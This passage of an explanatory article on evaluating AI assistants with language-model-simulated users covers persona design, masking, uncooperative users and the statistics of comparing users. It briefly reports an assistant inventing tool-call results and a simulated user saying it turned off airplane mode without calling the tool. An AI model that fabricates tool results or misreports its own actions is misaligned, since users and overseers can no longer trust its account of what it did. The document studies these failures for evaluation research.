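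GPT-4o kept the user's role in 38.85% of items and UserLM-8b in 93.95%. They scored 70.95% and 94.65%, respectively, on keeping the goal. The smaller GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4o on both probes, so a more capable assistant does not necessarily make a more consistent simulated user. USP-8b, an earlier model that other researchers had trained on user messages, scored higher than UserLM-8b on both, with 98.05% for role and 97.55% for goal.

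The assistant's reply comes before the simulator has written anything, so the 55-point difference on role is much easier to attribute to the simulators than it would be after a free conversation. It is less clear that a high score means a simulator is more humanlike. Naous and colleagues give no human results for either probe, and a real person might well offer a guess when an assistant asks for the answer, which would count as a failure. The probes also can't measure how much a lapse would change an assistant's task reward. The researchers examined that separately, with GPT-4o replying live.

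Scripting works here because it stops after one message. In a longer script, the replies soon stop fitting what the user said. Suppose the assistant's first scripted reply asks for an order number and its second begins by thanking the user for it. This makes sense if the user gives the number, but a user that asks how long refunds take is thanked for a number it never gave. From then on, the test measures how the user copes with an assistant that ignores it. If each user message has an 80% chance of suiting the next scripted reply, independently of the others, only 41% of conversations still make sense after four messages.

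The damage also varies between users. A script taken from a conversation with one user suits similar users, but the more a user differs from the original, the more often the replies miss the point. Both users then receive the same words, but the replies seem responsive to only one of them. A researcher can limit this problem by testing many short histories and measuring one new user message after each. However, if a history contains several user messages, the simulator has to continue from messages it might never have written.

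## Varying the simulated user

With the assistant fixed, the broadest way to vary the simulated user is to have a different model play it. A researcher can also keep the same model and change its prompt, its persona or how much information reaches the assistant. A narrower change makes it easier to find the cause of a difference in score, provided it doesn't also alter other parts of the user's behavior.

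### Swapping the model

Models playing the user differ in vocabulary, pace and patience, and in the errors they make when following private instructions. Seshadri and colleagues found a nine-point spread in GPT-4o's score across four user models. This shows that the score depends on the user model, but not which of these differences caused the spread.

Naous and colleagues measured some of what changes when one simulated user replaces another. As the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored an average of 74.6 when GPT-4o also played the user, 73.2 with GPT-4o mini and 57.4 with UserLM-8b, the model they had trained on real users' messages. UserLM-8b repeated required information much more often than GPT-4o did as the user (54.3% against 9.4%), left out more of the optional details (37.7% against 14.6%) and varied more in pace and wording. It also made more demands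 that were not in its instructions (43.8% against 1.1%).

Any of these habits could explain part of the 17-point drop. About a fifth of the added demands dictated names, and another fifth restricted the code, for example by banning Python's built-in min and max functions. An assistant that obeys such a demand may fail a test written for the original task, so some of the drop may come from the changed task rather than a harder conversation. Researchers can use a user model trained on real people's messages to find out how an assistant copes with the way those people write, but not which feature of their writing causes the trouble.

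Simulated users can also behave differently and still produce similar scores. GPT-4o mini repeated required information more than three times as often as GPT-4o, yet the assistant's scores with the two differed by only 1.4 points.

Changing the size of the model that plays the user is not a reliable way to vary the user's quality. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b as a weaker and a stronger user. Qwen3.5-4B, an assistant with no training on the tasks, succeeded in 35.3% of conversations with the smaller model and 39.2% with the larger. This difference of 3.9 points is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated evaluations, which was over 7 points. For assistants trained on the tasks, which user was easier depended on the training.

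### Personas are bundles of traits

Many researchers vary the simulated user by giving the same model different personas. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually detailed system for this, built at PayPal. Each persona has 23 settings. Six are circumstances, such as age bracket and device. Twelve are traits, such as patience and digital literacy, each with a value from 0 to 1. The other five are emotional states, which the program adjusts to the scenario. For example, a disputed charge adds 0.25 to frustration and subtracts 0.20 from trust.

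For each conversation, the program adds random noise to the traits, rounds every trait and emotion to low, medium or high, and puts a prewritten sentence for each into the simulated user's prompt. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, which moves 14.7% of traits out of the category set in the profile. That is nearly two of the twelve traits in an average conversation, so even the same named persona varies slightly from one conversation to the next.

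The settings allow almost six trillion prompts, but the experiments used eight ready-made profiles. Khedar and colleagues evaluated 64,698 conversations. In the largest of their three collections, with 49,331 conversations, the assistant achieved the user's goal in 67.0% of conversations with the easiest profile, a knowledgeable and cooperative customer, and 51.2% with a budget-conscious one. This 15.8-point difference shows that the combination of traits in a profile matters, but not which trait is responsible, because the profiles differ in many traits at once. The conversations also came from 312 scenarios in 17 projects, and Khedar and colleagues do not say whether they tested every profile on the same scenarios.

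A *factorial design* separates the effects of different factors by testing every combination of their levels. Khedar and colleagues combined three profiles with four wordings of the request, ranging from "Dispute this charge" to a vague remark that something is wrong with the account. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the assistant achieved the goal.

| Wording of the request | Tech-savvy user | Error-prone user | Budget-conscious user |
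|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 72.1 | 61.2 | 58.4 |
| Medium | 68.3 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Complex | 61.5 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Vague | 54.8 | 36.5 | 39.1 |

The numbers poorly fit Khedar and colleagues' conclusion that the effects of persona and wording simply add up. The gap between the tech-savvy and error-prone users grows from 10.9 points with simple requests to 18.3 with vague ones. Vagueness lowers the odds of success by a factor of 2.1 or 2.2 for the tech-savvy and budget-conscious users, but by 2.7 for the error-prone user. The table has no margins of error, so this larger drop could be chance, but the figures are not evidence that the two influences are independent.

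The same approach could separate the effects of the traits inside a profile. Twelve traits with two levels each produce 4,096 combinations, far too many to run. Sixteen well-chosen profiles are enough to estimate the average effect of each trait, but only if the traits don't interact.

To show what the emotional settings do, Khedar and colleagues compared one profile, the "power user", in disputes and at checkout. This user questioned or rejected the assistant's responses 23% more often in disputes. But the situation changed along with the emotional settings, and a dispute gives any customer more to object to. Running the same dispute with and without the emotional settings would isolate their effect. *COGENT* (2026) describes a simulated user built for such paired runs, in which a researcher changes one part, such as memory or carefulness, and keeps the rest fixed. In one demonstration,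 a careless user submitted an appointment request without checking it first.

### Controlling what reaches the assistant

How much a simulated user discloses is easier to control than its character, because a program can track facts. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) starts from complete tasks, removes some of the information or makes it ambiguous, and gives the simulated user exactly that information. Each time the assistant asks a question, the user reports which of these facts the assistant requested. A program can therefore check whether the assistant asked for everything it needed, separately from whether it finished the task.

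Bao and colleagues leave the simulated user unchanged because, they argue, a vaguer prompt also changes what the user knows and wants and how it behaves. After the user writes a reply, they split it into sentences and, with a probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.4, replace each sentence with the word "inaudible". They never alter the opening message. If a lost sentence contained an order number, the assistant has to ask for it again or find it in the customer's account. The user still sees its own complete messages, so it doesn't know what the assistant missed.

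In the trajectory formula, the user's factors P(uₜ | hₜ) stay as they were. With m for the masking, the assistant's factors change from π(aₜ | hₜ, uₜ) to

$$\pi(a_t \mid m(h_t), m(u_t))$$

The program also chooses which sentences to remove by a fixed rule, so every sentence removed at the lower rate is also removed at the higher rate. Two conversations that begin identically therefore differ only in the extra sentences removed at the higher rate, until the assistant's replies start to differ.

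Masking lowered the success of every assistant in the main comparison. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, Qwen3.5-4B without further training fell from 46.7% to 40.5% at the lower masking rate and 32.0% at the higher. On ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction tasks, it fell from 77.3% to 72.6% and 69.0%. Repeated evaluations of this model differed by up to 4.9 points. The losses at the lower rate are close to that variation, while the 14.7-point loss on τ²-bench at the higher rate is well above it. Whether masking had a detectable effect also depended on the assistant. Qwen3-8B, which succeeded in only about 15% of the retail tasks without masking, showed no significant loss.

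A prompt warning the assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often after a loss but did not improve its success. Bao and colleagues then copied 150 ToolWOZ conversations at points where masking seemed to have removed a needed detail and continued each copy in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Making the assistant ask once for a repeat recovered 41% of that gain. A later audit found errors in the labels. In the 105 correctly labelled conversations, asking once recovered 25% of the gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning with masked users did not reliably help either.

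The user's knowledge, goals and instructions never changed, so these losses clearly began because the assistant received less of what the user wrote. The drawback is that the incompleteness is somewhat artificial. The assistant can see from the word "inaudible" that something is missing, whereas a customer who forgets to mention a constraint leaves no gap in the text.

### Users who don't cooperate

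Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, changed the user's behavior but tried to keep the information constant. They started from a cooperative user played by GPT-4.1 mini and added one of four behaviors with extra program modules:

- The user makes three additional requests that the assistant's tools can't fulfil.
- The user digresses into personal topics and complains if the assistant ignores them.
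- The user becomes impatient after failures or delays, with a probability that rises each time.
- The user sends very short messages or breaks off in the middle of a sentence.

A tracker records which pieces of information the user has conveyed and makes sure the user conveys the rest. If a final check finds that the assistant never received something, the program discards the conversation and runs it again. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain a lower score. Discarding conversations can introduce bias, however, because whether the user conveys everything also depends on the assistant. In tests that combined two behaviors, with GPT-4.1 mini as the assistant, about 90% or more of conversations passed the check on the first attempt, so the bias there is probably small.

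Five assistants were each tested with all five simulated users, which makes this a crossed design. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over four runs, on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older collection of dialogues.

| Assistant | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
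| GPT-4.1 nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |

On 157 tasks from τ-bench, digression by the simulated user lowered every assistant's score by between 5 and 9 points. The effects of the other behaviors varied more between assistants. Impatience lowered Llama's score by 15 points and GPT-4.1 mini's by 2. Requests for unavailable services barely affected Qwen3-30B but lowered the score of the much larger Qwen3-235B by 15 points, apparently because it began to invent the results of tool calls. Testing only one of these assistants would have given a misleading picture of which users are difficult.

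Part of this interaction is built into the users. The digressing user complains only when the assistant ignores its small talk, and the impatient one gets angrier with each failure. GPT-4.1 nano provoked the most complaints, and many of its conversations then reached the 30-step limit. A weak assistant therefore faces a worse-tempered user than a strong one, although the same program controls both. This design is reasonable because real customers react to failure too, but it means that assistants tested with the "impatient user" don't all get the same treatment.

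### One fault at a time

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic set of single changes in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on things like web apps and games, and had a simulated user replay each one from a profile of the original person. Every replay with a deliberate fault had a control with the same source session, opening message, files, assistant and user model.

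There were ten faults. Two changed what the user wanted, by giving it a different goal or no constraints beyond those in the opening message. Three changed how it communicated, by giving it another writing style, switching its language or making it state all its requirements at the start. One made the user so helpful that it debugged the assistant's code, and another made it so easily satisfied that it approved broken work. In the remaining three, the user stopped early, favored one particular assistant, or stayed dissatisfied whatever the assistant did because the original person had been dissatisfied.

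Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used the pairs to test four existing methods for judging simulated users. A method counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures reliably scored the faulty replays below their controls. The methods adapted from the SimulatorArena and SWE-Together studies each detected six of the ten faults, and the one adapted from VISTA detected five. The similarity index from the Sim2Real study detected none. All four methods missed the simulated user that favored one assistant. This is a serious gap because that fault changed the assistants' scores and ranks.

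Some of the simulated user's faults looked like improvements. When it approved broken work, the faulty group of replays almost always scored higher than the controls on VISTA's best measure. When it stopped early, the conversations were closer in length to real ones, because the unaltered simulator talked more than people do.

A new set of measures by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults. They designed the set in response to the gaps they had found, so this result is not an independent test. The set also detects faults much better across many replays than in a single one. When single replays were compared, its best measure rated the control as better in only 53% to 75% of pairs for eight of the ten faults. A good overall rating for a simulated user is therefore weak evidence that a particular trait is as the researcher intended.

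### What a prompt changes besides its target

Most researchers vary the simulated user by adding a sentence to the prompt rather than building modules or matched replays. After finding that simulated users were much more polite than people, Seshadri and colleagues told the user to include expressions such as "please" and "sorry" at most once or twice in a conversation. GPT-4o played both the user and the assistant on 18 tasks, which the researchers had sorted into six difficulty levels by the number of successes in five runs. With the new sentence, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another level and overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%.

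Seshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt, but chance could produce much the same result. If a task has a true success rate of 80%, two sets of five runs will have different numbers of successes about 68% of the time, even with an identical prompt. Overall, three fewer conversations out of 90 succeeded. They do not report a second set of runs with the old prompt, or how polite the user was with the new one, so it is unclear whether the sentence changed politeness, something else or very little.

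In the Sim2Real study, Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini behave more like a person by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared GPT-5 mini under this prompt, GPT-5 mini under the standard prompt, and people on the same 50 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The figures in the table are percentages of the user's messages, except in the second row, which gives a share of the user's words.

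| Behavior | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite expressions | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words in the first two messages | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Clarifying questions | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Emotion | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Change of approach | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Dashes | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |

The prompt made the user less polite and slower to disclose information, as intended. But uncertainty rose above the human level, emotion fell although the prompt asked for frustration, and the use of dashes, which the prompt did not address, rose further. The study's index of overall similarity to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The fall in emotion may be due to chance, since rates around 1% in 50 conversations come from only a few messages, but the increases in uncertainty and dashes are harder to dismiss. If the assistant's success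 had also changed, the change could not have been attributed to slower disclosure alone.

### Check the messages before the scores

Experimental psychologists use a *manipulation check* to confirm that a treatment changed what it was supposed to change. For a simulated user, this means measuring its messages before looking at any score. Shim and colleagues tested a version of their uncooperative user that relied on a prompt alone. When the prompt told it to be impatient and send incomplete messages, GPT-4.1 mini's success on MultiWOZ fell only from 93.5% to 92.4%. When modules enforced the same two behaviors, success fell from 92.7% to 80.1%. Without a manipulation check, a researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that the assistant handles such users well, when the simulated user had probably not behaved like one.

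Simple counts are often enough for this check. Zhou and colleagues measured, among other things, words per message, the share of messages with three words or fewer, the share containing a polite expression, and the number of order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message. The check should cover both the intended trait and the traits that were supposed to stay the same, because side effects like the extra dashes go unnoticed unless someone counts them. If several traits changed, the experiment can still measure the effect of the prompt as a whole, and the report should describe the result that way.

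Counts are less useful for traits that appear in decisions more than in wording. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) creates situations where a user with the trait should choose differently from one with the opposite trait, without mentioning the trait in the task. A program then checks what the simulated user did. This is more reliable than asking the model whether it is patient, since a model can describe itself as patient and still give up after one failure.

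A count taken over whole conversations depends on the assistant as well as the user. In the masking experiments, the same user, with nothing masked, wrote an average of 28.7 sentences per conversation with one trained assistant and 19.1 with another. Measuring only opening messages, or single replies to the same scripted history, avoids this problem but misses traits that develop only after repeated failures.

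A pilot on separate tasks is the best place to check that the simulated user shows the intended trait, because the researcher can still revise the prompt. Keeping only the later conversations in which the trait appeared can bias the results. For example, if an impatient user loses its temper only when the assistant fails, the angry conversations will all be failures. Keeping only those will make the assistant seem to handle impatience badly, even if the anger had no effect on it.

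## Telling a user effect from random variation

A manipulation check can confirm that two simulated users behave differently, but a gap between the assistant's scores with each may still be chance, because the same assistant and user rarely produce the same score twice. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who introduced τ-bench, found that leading assistants of the time would succeed in all of eight runs on fewer than 25% of the retail tasks. In Sierra's published results for GPT-4o as the assistant, the chance of completing a retail task was 60.4% in one run and 49.1% in both of two runs. About 11.3% of tasks therefore pass in the first run and fail in the second, and as many do the reverse, so the result changes between two runs of the same setup on nearly 23% of the tasks.

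### Where the variation comes from

The assistant and the simulated user both choose their words partly at random. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding assistants on 500 tasks, ten times per configuration. Scores from single runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature zero. In one pair of runs, the model's first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. The model then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and it fixed the bug only in the second.

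Those assistants worked without a simulated user. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a simulated user also diverged at temperature zero in *VitaBench*, a benchmark of tasks such as food delivery and travel booking.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A lower temperature changes the model's behavior, so a task that succeeded 60% of the time may now always succeed, and one that succeeded 40% of the time may always fail. The variation between runs then becomes variation between tasks, which repeated runs can't average out.

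The choice of tasks is another source of variation. A different set of 115 retail requests might have suited one of the users better, and repeating the original 115 can't show this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation from the choice of tasks data noise and variation between runs prediction noise. Data noise matters when the claim is about retail requests in general rather than those 115 tasks alone.

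The last source of random variation is the judge. A language model may give the same conversation different scores, while τ-bench's scoring program always gives it the same one. Scoring saved conversations twice measures this variation, but finding the judge's consistent errors requires human ratings. In *VitaBench*, the judge's verdict matched the human one on 95% of the tasks checked. If its verdicts on the other 5% mostly favor one user's style, more runs won't remove that bias.

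### Comparing users on the same tasks

Because task difficulty cancels when both users face the same tasks, the comparison is also less noisy. For n tasks, with s₁ and s₂ as the two users' scores on a task, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_1)+\mathrm{Var}(s_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_1,s_2)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when both users tend to succeed on the same tasks, so a paired analysis is more precise than one that treats the two scores as unrelated. The paired analysis needs no extra runs, provided the researcher keeps each user's result on each task.

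With one run per task for each user, the usual choice is McNemar's test. It ignores tasks on which both users pass or both fail, and checks whether the remaining tasks split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If 29 of 115 tasks pass with only one user, 20 with the first and 9 with the second, the pass rates differ by 9.6 points and the p-value is 0.06. A split of 21 to 8 gives a difference of 11.3 points and a p-value of 0.02.

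With several runs per task, the researcher can average each user's runs on each task, subtract one user's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from the 115 differences. It would be a mistake to treat three runs of 115 tasks as 345 independent results, because anything that makes a task suit one user affects all three of its runs. Results from related tasks aren't independent either. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test.

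For more than two users, a mixed-effects logistic model can analyze all the runs together. For user j and task k, it sets the log-odds of success to

$$\mu+\beta_j+\delta_k+(\beta\delta)_{jk}$$

The model treats the two task terms as random draws from a larger population of tasks. Leaving out the last term means assuming that changing the user shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every task, which usually makes the error bars too narrow.

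A good check on any of these methods is to compare a user with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If an analysis finds a "user effect" in much more than 5% of these tests, its error bars are too small.

### The four-user experiment again

Seshadri and colleagues ran the 115 retail tasks three times with each of their four users.

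| Simulated user | Average success, % | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 | 3.5 |

The largest gap is 8.9 points, between the two Claude models. The standard deviations describe single runs, so the standard error of the gap between two three-run averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.3^2+3.5^2}{3}}\approx 2.8$$

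The gap is 3.2 times its standard error. With so few runs, significance at the 5% level requires a ratio of 2.8 instead of the usual 1.96, so the gap is significant, with a p-value of about 0.03.

Four users form six pairs, and this gap is the largest of the six, so the significance threshold needs correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by six, which gives 0.0083. The gap is not significant at that threshold. If all four users are equally variable, however, we can pool their standard deviations. This lowers the standard error to 2.2 and the p-value to about 0.003, which makes the gap significant even after the correction.

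The result depends on this choice because three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. The 95% interval for the true value runs from about half the measured value to six times it. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of these benchmarks, reports standard deviations over three runs that range from 0.5 to 9.2 points. Two equally variable users would produce standard deviations at least as far apart as 1.2 and 3.3 about 23% of the time, so GPT-4o's low figure may be due to chance.

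Results for individual tasks give a much better estimate of the noise. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five runs, using the individual answers made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller than using only the five averages. A rough calculation is possible from Sierra's figures. 11.3% of tasks pass and then fail, so the variance per task is 0.113 and the standard deviation for a whole run is √(0.113/115), or 3.1 points. If the noise was similar in Seshadri and colleagues' runs, the standard error of the 8.9-point gap is 2.6 points, and the gap remains significant after correction for six pairs. The user effect is therefore probably real on these 115 tasks.

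None of these calculations includes the choice of tasks. Let σ² be the variance between runs, K the number of runs per user and ω the standard deviation, across tasks, of the true difference between the two users. The full standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+2\sigma^2/K}{n}}$$

ω can't be calculated from the published averages. If it is 15 points, the standard error is 2.9 and the gap is still significant after the correction. If it is 30 points, the standard error is 3.8, the gap is no longer significant after the correction, and its 95% interval extends from about 1.5 to 16 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably an easier user for GPT-4o than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but nine points is a very rough estimate of the difference.

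### Why a range exaggerates

Researchers often summarize such an experiment by the range from the lowest score to the highest. The range grows with the number of users even if they are all equally easy. With two users, chance alone produces a range that averages 1.1 times the standard error of a single score. The average rises to 2.1 times with four users, 2.7 with seven and 3.1 with ten.

*UserProxyBench* tested seven users once each on 50 airline tasks. The success rates were .64, .80, .84, .88, .88, .88 and .92, a range of .28. Their average is about .83, so the standard error of one score is

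$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83\times0.17}{50}}\approx 0.053$$

Multiplying by 2.7 gives an expected range of .14 from independent noise alone, which is half of the observed range. But the noise was not fully independent, because all seven users faced the same tasks. In Sierra's retail results, a little under half of the variance comes from differences between runs. If the same holds for the airline tasks, the expected range falls to about .10.

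The full range of .28 is too wide to be plausibly due to chance, but it depends on one user, GPT-5.4 mini, with which the assistant scored .64. The assistant also scored lowest with that user on the retail tasks, which makes chance an even less likely explanation. The other six scores have a range of .12, which is what independent noise would produce on average and is not unusual even after allowing for the shared tasks. The difference between .88 and .92 is two tasks. These results are good evidence that GPT-5.4 mini lowers the assistant's airline score, but they don't establish a ranking of the other six users.

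A more informative report gives the difference for every pair, with an interval and a correction for the number of pairs (21 for seven users). *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Another option is to run the highest and lowest users again and estimate their gap from the new runs only, so that the lucky and unlucky runs that put them at the extremes don't inflate the estimate.

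### How many tasks, and how many runs

It is better to work out before the experiment how small an effect it could detect. Let δ be the gap of interest and ψ the share of tasks that pass with one user and fail with the other. With one run per task, the number of tasks needed is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. If a quarter of tasks change outcome between the two users, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 780 tasks. On average, 117 of them would pass only with the first user and 78 only with the second. Comparing success rates of 75% and 70% without pairing would take about 1,250 tasks per user. With 115 tasks, even the paired test can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

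A quarter is a realistic assumption, since Sierra's figures imply that nearly 23% of tasks change outcome between runs with the same user. It also agrees with a rule of thumb from Wang's comparisons of language models that the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which gives 0.21 for a success rate of 70%.

Few benchmarks have 780 suitable tasks, and each new task has to be written and checked, so running the existing tasks several times is easier. But more runs reduce only the σ² part of the standard error, while more tasks reduce both parts. The table gives the smallest gap, in points, that a paired comparison can detect with 80% power, using the σ² from Sierra's results.

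| Tasks × runs per user | Conversations per user | User effect varies little by task (ω = 15 points) | User effect varies widely by task (ω = 30 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 × 1 | 115 | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| 115 × 3 | 345 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| 345 × 1 | 345 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 115 × 10 | 1,150 | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| 1,150 × 1 | 1,150 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

If the user effect is similar across tasks, the first few extra runs per task are almost as useful as new tasks. If the effect varies widely, going from three runs to ten helps little. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two language models answer the same questions, which favors repeated runs. Those comparisons didn't involve simulated users, so a pilot with several runs per task is the best way to estimate ω and σ².

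Published advice on the number of runs often doesn't account for the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per assistant are enough to detect a 2-point improvement on a fixed set of 500 coding tasks. Han and colleagues recommend four runs because these reduced the mean squared error by 77.5% compared with one, while eight brought only a marginal further reduction. With any independent noise, averaging four runs cuts the squared error by 75%, or by 77.4% when the runs come from a pool of 32, as they did here. Eight runs from that pool would cut it by about 90%. These figures give no particular reason to stop at four, and they too assume a fixed set of tasks.

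*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows how much uncertainty can remain after many runs. It reports 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks, over 10,000 attempts per model. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of attempts, with a 95% interval from 43.1% to 49.4%. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 507 tasks from the originals, with repeats allowed, and keeps all 20 results of each task together. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Comparing two users on the same tasks would remove the part due to task difficulty, but not the part due to some tasks suiting one user better.

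Finding no significant difference in a small experiment does not show that the simulated users are interchangeable. If a quarter of 115 tasks change outcome when the simulated user is swapped, and the observed gap is 5 points, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 14 points. The users might be equally easy, or one might raise the assistant's score by more than the 8.9-point gap between the two Claude models.

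## Finding out how the user changed the score

Suppose a researcher has run enough tasks to be confident that an assistant scores 15 points lower with a new simulated user. The new user may behave more like a real person, mentioning things late and wording them badly. It may break its instructions, for instance by ending the conversation while the assistant is still working. Or it may have altered the task by adding a demand that the scoring program doesn't account for. Only the first explanation is a reason to trust the lower score more than the higher one, and the researcher can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

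To find out how the simulated user changed the score, the researcher has to assess the user's side of the conversation separately. How well the user follows its instructions and how closely it resembles a real person need separate measures, because the two can conflict. Under τ²-bench's rules, simulated users must wait until the assistant asks for a piece of information before giving it. Yet Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that real chatbot users reveal on average 56% of what they want in their first message. A simulated customer who opens with a name and phone number therefore breaks the rule but may still be lifelike.

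### A separate score for the user

Jain and Sandhu built *UserProxyBench* to measure instruction fidelity. They used 375 tasks from the τ-bench family: 114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking. GPT-5.5 was always the assistant, and seven models were each tested as the user, with one conversation per task.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria for each task, 2,141 in total. It worked from the user's private instructions, the general rules for simulated users and a list of the user's tools. It also saw one sample conversation to learn what situations could arise. Every criterion had to quote the instruction behind it and concern only the user. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user.

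The criteria cover four kinds of failure: inventing facts, giving information before the assistant asks, departing from the goal, and withholding information or skipping an action that the assistant requested. If conversation i has m applicable criteria, c₁ to cₘ, its score is

$$f_i=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{c_{ij}\text{ passes}\}$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the criterion passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the whole product zero. The User Fidelity Score is the average of f over all N conversations:

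$$\text{UFS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

This is a strict standard. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a user with a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, would score only about 0.75.

| Simulated user | Reward, all domains | Fidelity, all domains | Reward, telecom | Fidelity, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.711 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.947 | 0.474 |
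| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.895 | 0.254 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.781 |
| Gemma 26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.947 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.895 | 0.325 |

Reward is a poor measure of how well the simulated user behaved. Across the seven users, the correlation between overall reward and overall fidelity is about 0.5, but it falls to zero without GPT-5.4 mini, which is lowest on both. In telecom, the assistant earned exactly the same reward with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the user as it did with GPT-4.1 mini, although Sonnet broke an instruction in more than half of its conversations and GPT-4.1 mini did so in about a quarter.

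Overall, the user broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations where the assistant succeeded. Telecom accounts for about two-thirds of these cases, and the rate across the other three domains was roughly 13%. In one successful telecom conversation, Gemma 26B said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode.

### Breaches that the reward misses

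The most common failure was early disclosure, with 480 cases. Jain and Sandhu compared the assistant's pass rate with and without each kind of failure, separately for each combination of user and domain. Early disclosure lowered the pass rate by an average of 0.043, but the median effect was an increase of 0.033, and the direction varied. Its effect on the assistant's behavior was clearer. In successful conversations with an over-disclosing user, the assistant made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. Such a user makes the task easier by leaving the assistant less information to gather, while the reward stays about the same.

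Departing from the goal was much rarer, with 134 cases, but it accounts for the 52-point difference in pass rate mentioned earlier. The assistant may cause some of this drop, because the category includes users who accept an insufficient outcome, which they can do only after the assistant offers one. The comparison also left out any combination of user and domain with fewer than five conversations on either side. Since the 134 cases were spread over 28 combinations, this rule probably excluded several combinations.

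Because the fidelity score combines these failures, two users with the same score can fail in different ways. When Jain and Sandhu removed the criteria on early disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. A researcher comparing users should therefore report each kind of failure separately.

The experiment has several weaknesses. It used one assistant and one run per task, and the same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations against them. One of the researchers did the only human check, reading ten tasks in full and reviewing 50 further criteria and judgments. In telecom, a program could check the grader's work by looking for repairs that the user should have made on its phone. It found 54 conversations with a missing repair, and in 23 of them the grader had passed every criterion. This shows that a language model reading a transcript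 can easily fail to notice a missing action, although counting these omissions would not change the ranking of the users in telecom.

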